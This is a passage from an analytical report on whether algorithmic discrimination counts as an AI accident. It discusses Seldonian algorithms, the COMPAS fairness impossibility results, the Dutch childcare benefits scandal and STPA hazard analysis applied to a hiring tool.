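The medical experiment concerned people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before meals. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which can lead to confusion, coma or death. A program called a bolus calculator works out the dose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can adjust the calculator to the individual. The researchers used a detailed simulator of human metabolism instead of real patients. They required a high probability that no new dosing policy would increase low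 blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased it. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed one, and it could safely improve on the original policy with one to five months of data.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the research, a diabetologist limited the standard algorithm to a range of policies with sensible doses. The algorithm still frequently returned policies that made hypoglycaemia more common.

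### Why a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared fault

The two standard algorithms in these experiments failed for different reasons, although the same kind of constraint prevents both failures, which can make sexism and an overdose look like the same kind of failure. The grade predictors had an objective that left fairness out, which fits the second premise of the argument. The insulin algorithm's objective already penalised low blood sugar. The algorithm chose bad policies because it had to estimate each policy's effects from limited data, and its estimates were sometimes wrong. In the 2016 paper's terms, the first failure came from the objective and the second from learning badly with too little data.

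The Seldonian method works on both because it tests the result, whatever the cause. That makes it a good method, but its success is weak evidence about what caused the harm. A company could write a limit on electricity use in the same form, and that wouldn't make high electricity use a kind of discrimination.

The method also can't prevent every accident. Thomas and colleagues say that it doesn't address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered", citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Someone has to think of sex discrimination before writing a limit on it. The method can still prevent some unexpected harm, since the user may be surprised by how large the gap would have been, but it won't prevent a disparity that nobody thought of.

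The method also cannot correct a bad label. The hospital algorithm might well have passed a safety test that required equal average errors in predicted spending, within a reasonable tolerance. A change of setting can also invalidate a test on old data, though the UMass researchers' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* reports later work on training classifiers in one city that remain fair in another with different demographics.

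Another difficulty with the grade experiment is that someone could reasonably have wanted a different limit. Thomas and colleagues chose equal average errors and say that their definition doesn't capture every form of discrimination. On their website, they consider a user who instead wants equal average predictions for men and women. Suppose women's real grades were 0.3 points higher on average. By underpredicting women's grades relative to men's by that amount, the standard algorithms would have given both sexes equal average predictions. That user would have been content with the standard algorithms and would have found the corrected one unfair. The data may not look like this, but the example shows that saying the designers want a fair system doesn't specify what they want.

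### COMPAS and the two meanings of a fair risk score

In 2016 that ambiguity became a public dispute. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in several US states have used such tools in decisions about bail, sentencing or parole. Journalists at ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what the defendants did over the next two years. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported that the tool predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants, but made mistakes "in very different ways". "Higher risk" in the table means a score of 5 or more.

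| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, now called equivant, looked at the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion. The company based its defence on the third row, which shows that defendants with a higher-risk label were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups, with Black defendants, if anything, slightly more likely.

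The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2. This affects the third row, since too many reoffenders in the data make higher-risk labels look more accurate. It hardly affects the first two, because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who didn't. Correcting the mistake therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's complaint.

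A more accurate count could not have ended the dispute in any case. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both sides. The proof takes only a few lines and uses four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
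- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool labels low-risk.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high-risk. For every PPV correct high-risk labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong high-risk labels is

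p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

There are (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend. Dividing the wrong labels by that number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in base rates must produce a difference in false positive rates. The only exceptions are a PPV of 1, where no high-risk label is wrong, and a tool that identifies no reoffenders.

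Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and predictions of reoffending have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. In group A, 50% of people reoffend, and in group B, 30% do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Labelled high-risk and don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
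| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A designer could make both error rates equal across the groups by raising group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent. The tool would then label 460 people in group B high-risk, 180 correctly and 280 wrongly. People labelled high-risk would have a 39 per cent chance of reoffending in group B and a 60 per cent chance in group A. A judge who treated the two labels alike would treat people with quite different risks the same way.

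In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Putting these into the formula, with the other figures from ProPublica's analysis, gives false positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what the journalists found. Some critics thought ProPublica had counted too many people as higher risk and that a cutoff of 7 would have been more suitable, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff too.

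*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores, with no cutoff. It considers three conditions. Calibration means that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of reoffending in either group. Balance for the negative class means that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for people who do. Northpointe's defenders had shown that COMPAS was calibrated, while ProPublica complained that it violated both balance conditions.

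All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of these situations. The proof assumes that the tool has the exact probability of reoffending for people with any given set of characteristics, so more data won't help unless it adds information that makes prediction nearly perfect. Replacing the software with a panel of judges won't help either, because the theorem also applies to human decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to settle the conflict.

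### Which criterion matters depends on the use

The effect of each choice depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to anyone who scores above the cutoff. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longer and shorter sentences. If defendants labeled lower-risk got one year in prison and those labeled higher-risk got two, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended served about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

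Some risk scores are used to select people for help instead. Chouldechova mentions a tool for federal offenders under supervision after conviction, where a high score can lead to something that may look more like a benefit than a penalty. A high false positive rate in such a programme would mean that some people received help they didn't need. This is much less serious than an undeserved year in prison, and the group with the lower rate might even be the one with grounds for complaint. So a vendor who sells one score for both purposes can't build in a single fairness criterion that is correct for both. Chouldechova writes more generally that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

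### Is choosing a criterion the same as correcting an error?

Someone who accepts the specification argument can say that none of this refutes it, because aims conflict in ordinary engineering too. A designer who wants a cleaning robot to be both fast and careful has to decide how much speed to give up to avoid breaking a vase, but a broken vase can still be the result of a bad specification. On this view, the theorems help designers by showing which combinations of criteria are unavailable. UMass explains that when a user asks for incompatible criteria, a Seldonian algorithm reports that it found no solution.

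The reply is right about designers who never thought about the matter. If a company builds a risk score without looking at its errors by race, it has left something out, even if there were several defensible ways to include it. Such a company may be surprised by ProPublica's table, and its case would look much like Amazon's.

But the reply uses "specification problem" in two senses. Designers may fail to put something they want into the objective, or they may not have decided what they want. Only the first is a mismatch between what they want and what they specify, which a better objective could correct. When a company has considered both criteria, chosen equal predictive value, and built a tool that delivers it, the tool does what its designers wanted. ProPublica objects to that choice. A different choice would make some people better off and others worse off, and the formula doesn't show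 which choice is the mistake.

In the vase example, one person owns both the robot and the vase, so there is no conflict over what the robot should do. A risk score affects people who want different things. The judge wants a label to mean the same for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a wrong label. Who gets to choose between these aims is a political question.

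Jan Leike, who helped present the tutorial that put fairness and alignment together, made a similar distinction the same year in slides for another talk. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) defines the alignment problem as creating agents that act in accordance with the user's intentions. Under a separate heading, "Preference payload", it asks whose preferences the agent should follow and how designers should combine different users' preferences or trade them off. By that definition of alignment, COMPAS could be perfectly aligned with the courts that use it and still be open to ProPublica's complaint.

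Better methods of learning what people want would not remove the difficulty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) assumes that systems can learn users' intentions accurately enough to avoid specification problems in practice. Learning intentions could help with the hospital algorithm, whose users presumably wanted to find the sickest patients. It would help less in Broward County, where a system could learn a judge's intentions perfectly without learning what the defendant was owed. The research priorities panel at the ICLR workshop seems to have recognised part of this in 2019. Krakovna reports that the panel recommended more work on formal definitions of fairness, with more input from social scientists.

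Part of the COMPAS case could still be an ordinary specification failure. Risk tools typically use arrest as a proxy label for crime. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates exaggerate the real difference between the groups, and some of the gap in false positive rates comes from a poor measure of reoffending. Correcting the label would then reduce the conflict between fairness criteria without any change in values. But some conflict would remain unless the corrected base rates were equal or prediction were perfect.

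The theorems also affect the condition that an accident must be unexpected. When Northpointe built COMPAS, its designers may not have realised that equal predictive value would bring unequal false positive rates, and its public statements don't make clear whether they did. Chouldechova published a proof soon after ProPublica's article, as did Kleinberg and colleagues. A developer who has read either proof, knows that the base rates differ, and still chooses equal predictive value expects unequal error rates. The disparity is then not an accident in the 2016 sense, even if that choice was the best one available.

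## Is discrimination a political harm rather than a malfunction?

Many critics think the word "accident" is misleading, even when the designers of a biased system meant well and did not know it was biased, because the word suggests a breakdown in a system that otherwise works. They see discrimination as a political harm that comes from how a society distributes power and money, and they think changing it takes public argument more than better engineering.

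Several arguments support this view, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. They are also objections to different parts of the 2016 definition.

### Is a biased result a glitch?

People call a fault a glitch when they think it is minor and temporary. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that apparent glitches often reveal how a system normally works. One of her examples is a navigation app that read "Malcolm X Boulevard" aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The mistake is trivial, but it suggests something about who built and tested the app.

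Safiya Noble makes a similar case about search engines in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). In 2011, a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography among its top results. Noble connects this with Google's advertising business and a long history of degrading images of Black women. Google had improved the results for that search by the following year, but she found that searches for Latina and Asian girls still led to pornography. This supports her claim that the problem was not isolated. In *More Than a Glitch* (2023), the data journalist Meredith Broussard distinguishes passing glitches from serious bugs and argues that people too often treat racism, sexism and ableism in software as glitches.

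The common argument is roughly that an unequal society produces unequal records and a narrow group of engineers, so we should expect its software to be unequal too. If this is right, algorithmic discrimination doesn't meet the condition that an accident be unexpected. The argument fits the hospital algorithm, whose forecasts accurately reflected unequal spending.

However, a sociologist can predict that many products will be biased even when no engineer at a particular company has considered the possibility. The argument does show that the engineers' failure to consider this is rarely bad luck.

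The prediction is also sometimes wrong. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, language models favoured Black candidates and women. Companies afraid of scandal may have overcorrected, which would also be a social cause, but developers can't use a theory that explains bias in either direction to predict which way a model will be biased.

### When the owner gains from the harm

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to "an assumption of benevolent designer intent". They point out that a reward which benefits the company deploying a system can be "inherently harmful to another population". Powerful companies sometimes choose goals for their systems knowing that those goals will hurt people with less influence. If that is right, some harms that look like side effects were intended, or at least expected, and so do not count as accidents.

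Raji and Dobbe take three of the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and compare them with real cases. None of the cases is a system that discriminates in decisions about people, so they bear on discrimination only by analogy:

- In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida.
- Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their private records.
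- A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, which worked from medical guidelines and journals because privacy law kept it from patients' records.

The car crashes are relevant to whether the failures were expected. Raji and Dobbe say that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, and that the products "were *expected* to fail". Official investigators also criticised how people supervised the cars, which is a kind of cause that safety engineers study. Watson's makers used a poor substitute for the data they needed, which has little to do with hidden motives. The centre closed the programme before doctors trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, so it isn't clear that it harmed anyone.

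Only the Netflix case comes close to supporting the claim about knowing harm, because the company gained better recommendations while its subscribers lost privacy. Raji and Dobbe call the threat to privacy clear and doubt that Netflix would have backed down without legal pressure. They may be right, but they don't show what the company knew when it released the records. The universities described earlier are a better example, because their gain from attracting richer applicants with discounts depends on moving money away from poorer ones.

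"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines accidents as harms that nobody wanted and mentions deliberate abuse separately, so it also isn't quite fair to say that its definition assumes good intentions. A doctor who studies accidental poisoning doesn't assume that nobody poisons people deliberately. The objection is stronger against people who apply the definition while assuming that a company wanted to be fair.

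It also draws attention to owners who know that a system will harm other people and don't mind. They aren't misusing the system in the usual sense, but the harm doesn't surprise them either. A research field that divides harms into accidents and misuse has no obvious place for such cases, which may include a good deal of discrimination.

### Whether to automate the decision at all

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues describe five "traps" for researchers who try to make software fair. A sociotechnical system is a technical system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. One trap is to model only the software, when the fairness of a decision also depends on what people do with its output. Another is to overlook that the best solution may involve no technology.

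Kentucky's use of risk scores in bail decisions shows why the first of these matters. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes research which found that the scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both races. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in more racially mixed cities, which nobody could have discovered by examining the algorithm alone.

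Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook on fairness quoted earlier in this report, has since become disillusioned with much of the field. He thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error", because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making process. He asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still have been using it to lock people up for crimes they had not committed, and many people would object to that whatever the defendants' race.

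Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind an applicant in a video, one product gave the same performance a much higher score. A tool like that could pass a common kind of bias audit by rejecting men and women at equal rates, even if it couldn't identify good workers. Narayanan thinks it would still harm applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, a pattern that can't be detected by a fairness measure applied to one system at a time.

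Narayanan argues that some disputes have no scholarly answer. In 2016, journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. In Narayanan's view, it is up to democratic politics to decide how much of the damage done by past segregation a delivery company should repair. The theorems about COMPAS leave the same kind of choice open.

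This argument bears on the condition that the harm be traceable to a fault in design or training. The faults that Amodei and colleagues list, such as a wrong objective or poor data, occur after someone has chosen the system's task. One could stretch "poor design" to cover the decision to build the system, but their account takes the task as given. Harm that comes from a task nobody should have automated therefore fits the definition badly. The argument doesn't rule out ordinary faults in biased systems, and Narayanan accepts that some cases are just discriminatory algorithms.

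### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of these arguments because all of them seem to apply to it and investigators obtained the model's records. The Dutch state covers part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households, and up to 96 per cent for the poorest. It pays in advance, so parents who receive too much must pay it back. From 2011 the benefits office, which is part of the tax administration, focused increasingly on fraud. This focus was partly a political choice, and it grew stronger because a criminal group had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

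The best account of the software is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020. From 2013 the benefits office used a model that it trained on examples of correct and incorrect childcare benefit applications. Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and the points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but they couldn't see why the model had selected a family. During the check, the office could hold back payment and ask for documents.

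One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The May 2018 scorecard assigned 8 points for one answer, or if the information was missing, and −1 for the other. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, so the 8 points presumably went to non-citizens. Citizenship alone could not produce a high score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch.

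Staff also used nationality outside the model, and more crudely. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021).

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found both practices discriminatory because they distinguished between people by nationality without an objective justification. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, since it affects whether a foreigner may live in the country and therefore claim. But none of the model's indicators covered whether the applicant's residence was lawful, and the authority found that the office could have used the data less intrusively. It fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In 2022 it imposed a further fine of 3.7 million euros for a separate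 blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

Amnesty International was harsher, calling the model's use of nationality racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this, because a model that gives points for not being Dutch scores people by nationality, even if it doesn't distinguish among other nationalities.

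By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims of the benefits system. People from immigrant backgrounds or poor households suffered disproportionately, and the cabinet, which resigned in January 2021, admitted that officials had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. How many of the victims the model selected is unknown. The data protection authority describes officials receiving the 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently each month. If that was the usual number, the model selected only about 3,000 applications between March 2016 and October 2018, the period when records show the citizenship indicator was in use. But the office also said it checked, in principle, every application with a score above 0.8, so the number may be higher. In either case, the model probably didn't select many of the victims.

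The office, not the model, decided what happened after a family was selected. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt was over 3,000 euros, the office automatically recorded intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

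Narayanan reasonably classifies the case as one of missing procedural protections. If the office had removed citizenship from the model in 2013, officials would probably have checked about as many families under the same rules, and a family with a missing signature would still have been ruined. A larger share of those families would have been Dutch. A programmer could fix the design fault behind the unequal selection, but the ruin came mainly from the rules and the lack of any real chance to appeal.

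Raji and Dobbe's argument about owners who benefit also fits this case. According to Amnesty International, to show that their new methods worked, the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost. This rewarded the authorities for taking money whether or not the accusation was true.

Even the unequal selection was not much of an accident. The harm was real and the design was faulty, but the extra checks on non-citizens did not surprise the designers. Anyone who read the scorecard could see the points for nationality, and the office used them because they helped predict incorrect applications. In the American terms introduced earlier, this is closer to disparate treatment than disparate impact.

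Using nationality in a risk score doesn't necessarily mean the designers were hostile to foreigners, because developers often feed a model every field they have and let training set the weights. Amnesty International may still be right that it reveals an assumption that some nationalities are more prone to fraud. The search through all Ghanaian applicants is better evidence of prejudice. So are the instructions described in Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*, which told staff to base fraud risk partly on nationality and appearance. But the people involved in these practices may not have been the ones who built the model.

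### When harm continues after a warning

People may learn about a harm that began as an accident and let it continue. The Dutch office received several warnings, though not all were about discrimination.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | A childminding agency discovers that the tax administration keeps a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities |
| 2016–2017 | Four public bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly put people in serious financial trouble |
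| April and July 2017 | The data protection authority receives two complaints about the use of nationality |
| July 2017 | The tax administration tells the authority that it doesn't select parents for extra checks by nationality |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families |
| October 2018 | The benefits office drops citizenship from the model |
| April 2019 | The office's director corrects the statement of July 2017 |
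| June 2019 | The office decides to stop retrieving nationality in fraud investigations |

Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported that one of the complaints came from a nursery where half the parents had lost their benefits. Almost all of those parents were of foreign origin.

Surprise stops being an excuse once someone who can change the system receives a warning specific enough to check. The general warnings about debt don't meet this standard for discrimination, although they made the financial ruin easier to foresee. The regulator's questions in 2017 do meet it, because someone only had to look at the scorecard to answer them correctly. The wrong answer need not have been a lie, since the people who wrote the letter may never have spoken to those who ran the model. But an organisation that answers a direct question from its regulator without checking can't later say with much credibility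 that the truth was unexpected.

Citizenship stayed in the model for about fifteen months after that answer. The office then removed it because training showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications, a change the office attributed to better public information and a better application form. Nothing in this explanation suggests that unfairness played any part, so the office might well have kept citizenship if it had remained a useful predictor.

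It is harder to say when a continuing harm becomes intended. It doesn't seem to become intended as soon as the people responsible know about it and carry on. A hospital that finds a bias in its software may need a few weeks to replace it, and switching it off at once could hurt more patients than leaving it on. During those weeks the hospital expects the harm but is trying to end it.

A better test is whether the people responsible would lose anything they wanted if the harm stopped without effort or expense on their part. An employer that tolerates a disparity because fixing it is expensive would be glad to see it vanish. That employer is indifferent or lazy and may deserve severe blame, but the disparity isn't one of its aims. If Amnesty's account of their incentives is right, the Dutch tax authorities did benefit from the harm, because the money taken from wrongly accused parents helped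 them show that their methods paid for themselves. This doesn't prove that any official wanted to accuse innocent people, but it removes the usual reason for assuming that none did, which is that they had nothing to gain.

People can come to expect a harm long before anyone intends it, which is a good reason to prefer the wording of the 2016 definition that includes "unexpected".

Warnings can also come from other people's failures. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's criticism of a Danish algorithm that uses nationality to look for people who have moved abroad while still receiving benefits. Amnesty said that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud. Three years after the Dutch cabinet fell, Danish officials could hardly be surprised that a welfare algorithm using nationality might discriminate, although they may have thought that citizenship was relevant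 to moving abroad in a way that it isn't to filling in a form. The Dutch tax administration was itself slow to finish dealing with the problem. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority was still asking it for a plan to test its automated selection tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

### Can a harm be both political and technical?

Defenders of the word "accident" can point to developers who did not know about a bias and corrected it when they found out. The maker of the hospital algorithm helped change its label. Narayanan gives other examples: Amazon abandoned its hiring tool, Facebook built a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain adverts, and a British police force changed a risk tool that had raised concerns about how often it flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks companies and governments have generally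 been willing to act when the problem was just a discriminatory algorithm.

He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. A repair made under pressure is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that didn't care would also make it. It does suggest that the company wasn't strongly attached to the disparity. On balance, these cases count against the claim that owners always want the discrimination, but they don't show that owners would have looked for it unprompted.

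A political cause also doesn't rule out a technical mechanism. If a bridge collapses after a government cuts its maintenance budget, the collapse has a political cause, but engineers can still explain which part broke. The hospital algorithm was biased both because the US health system spends less on Black patients and because a company chose spending as the label. Deepak P (2024) also combines the two views in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*. He calls a job rejection based on race or gender "a harm of misalignment", in which the software doesn't reflect the values of the society around it. Yet he worries that talk of AI safety could make systems that do structural harm seem respectable, especially if nobody has to explain the systems' decisions and the people they reject can't tell what happened.

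His worry is about how companies and governments use the word "safety", and it could be justified even if discrimination met all four conditions for an accident. The same is true of much political criticism. Someone can think "accident" correctly describes the hospital case and still object to a company's press office using it as a slogan.

The last reply, which has some merit, is that calling every disparity political doesn't identify which system to fix. Narayanan himself says that the more structural critics have engaged less with technical detail, which has tended to limit them to blunt questions such as whether to build a system at all. A reformer in Kentucky who knew only that American justice is unequal would not have known to look at how judges in different counties used the scores.

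Political criticism can still produce useful proposals that are specific enough for a government to carry out. Amnesty International recommended banning nationality data in law enforcement risk scores and self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights. It also recommended compulsory human rights assessments. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times. These proposals may go too far, since officials who check applications without software can also discriminate, and their reasons may be harder to inspect than a scorecard. The political critics' argument is weaker when they treat a narrow repair as pointless. Removing citizenship from the Dutch model in 2013 would have spared some families a check they got only because they weren't Dutch.

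## Does safety engineering's wider idea of an accident include discrimination?

The 2016 definition focuses on faults in design or training, so it mostly leaves out rules like those that ruined families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. System safety is a branch of safety engineering that American aerospace engineers began to develop in the 1950s. Its idea of a system includes management and regulation, so a bad rule can cause an accident just as a bad objective function can.

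### An accident as a loss

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines an accident as "an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". The loss must be one that stakeholders (people with an interest in the system) find unacceptable. Amodei and colleagues start from what the designer wanted. Starting from the loss instead changes all four of the 2016 conditions.

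Both definitions require harm, but Leveson's counts pollution, damaged property and failed missions as losses, as well as injuries. One spacecraft project she quotes counted it as an accident if microbes from Earth killed any life that might exist on an icy moon.

The designers' intentions lose their special place. An event must be undesired or unplanned, but Leveson doesn't specify by whom.

Leveson's definition doesn't require the harm to be unexpected. An earlier version, which Scott and Yampolskiy quote, describes an accident as "not necessarily unexpected". Road safety officials can predict roughly how many crashes a country will have next year, and the crashes are still accidents. So a company that releases speech software in 2026, knowing that such products often fail Black speakers, could have an accident in Leveson's sense even if it couldn't in the stricter 2016 sense.

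An accident can also happen when nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe how rental cars once brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars had to be towed. Every part had worked as its makers intended. Similarly, the hospital algorithm forecast spending accurately, and the harm came from using its forecasts to allocate care.

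### How management can cause an accident

Leveson argues that accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Pilots and software enforce some of these constraints, but managers, regulators, insurers, courts and an organisation's incentives also influence how people behave.

Leveson shows what this means with the loss of a military satellite. In April 1999 a rocket left the satellite, which had cost about $800 million, in a useless orbit. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 in the flight software instead of −1.992476. An investigation could have stopped there, but she asks why nobody caught the mistake:

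- The independent testers never tested the number that the rocket would actually use.
- Quality assurance staff checked only that the report containing the numbers had the right signatures.
- Staff at the launch site noticed odd readings a week before the launch, but had no formal channel for reporting them and relied on voicemail and email.
- After staff cuts, managers hadn't settled who should do the remaining checks, so nobody was responsible for checking the number once it was loaded.

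On her account all of these are causes, and correcting the number alone would have left the next rocket exposed to a similar mistake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems produce accidents in the ordinary course of their work. He thought accidents were inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. This description fits a nuclear power station better than a hiring department, which can usually stop for a week without serious harm. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow, and remarks that industries that regard accidents as an unavoidable part of progress have been less successful at preventing them.

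### Hazard analysis of a hiring tool

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such causes before anything goes wrong. Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores applications and automatically rejects those with low scores.

The analysts first name the losses that stakeholders want to prevent. Here the loss is the employer's rejection of qualified applicants because of a protected trait.

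Next they identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. A release of poisonous gas is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas away from the town. Here, the hazard is that the hiring process ranks equally qualified applicants differently because of a protected trait. Recruiters might read every application and correct the ranking in a quiet month, but they won't when they are busy. The description refers to the whole process because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes other causes easy to overlook.

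Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the process must rank equally qualified applicants alike, whatever their protected traits. If the process violates this constraint, a second one requires someone to detect the difference and prevent further rejections.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. For this invented employer it might contain the following:

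| Who or what | What they control | What feedback they get |
|---|---|---|
| Director of recruitment | The yearly contract and the hiring targets | Cost per hire and days taken to fill a vacancy |
| Fairness analyst | Nothing | Monthly pass rates by race and sex |
| Vendor | The model and the threshold | Complaints from the employer |
| Recruiters | Interviews and job offers | Impressions of applicants whom the tool passed |
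| Tool | Automatic rejections | Performance reviews of people whom the employer hired |

The table shows a problem before anyone has measured a disparity. The analyst sees the pass rates but can't act on them. The director could decline to renew the contract but never sees the pass rates, and nobody at the employer has the authority to stop the tool during the year. Leveson and Thomas mention this kind of flaw, in which feedback goes to people who can't act on it. An audit of error rates wouldn't find it, because the error rates would be the same whether or not anyone could stop the tool.

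Suppose the employer now gives the director the power to suspend the tool. The following step is to ask how this control action could itself be unsafe. STPA has four categories:

- **Not taking the action.** The director leaves the tool running while it is rejecting qualified women because of their sex.
- **Taking it in the wrong circumstances.** The director suspends the tool when the only replacement is a group of managers who are more biased.
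- **Taking it at the wrong time.** The director suspends the tool after the vacancies have been filled.
- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long.** The director ends the suspension before the vendor has corrected the fault.

The scenarios come last and explain why someone would act in these ways. The director might leave a biased tool running because the vendor's audit, which used another employer's applicants, misled her into thinking the tool was fair. She might know about the bias but leave the tool running because she earns a bonus for filling vacancies quickly. Or she might order a suspension that has no effect, because the applicant database keeps using the old scores.

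Each scenario suggests a further constraint. The director must see the employer's own pass rates every week, her bonus must not depend on speed alone, and a suspension must also block scores the tool has already produced. The audit is still necessary. STPA can identify who needs to know about a disparity, but someone has to measure it and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### What practitioners thought of the method

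Roel Dobbe, who wrote the criticism of benevolent designer intent with Deborah Raji, had already applied Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that choices about a model or algorithm alone can't make an AI system safe, so a hazard analysis has to include the people the system affects and the institutions around it.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about whether such methods would help. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining STPA, using a surgical technique as the example, and about ten minutes discussing it. She did the same for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), using a car tyre as the example.

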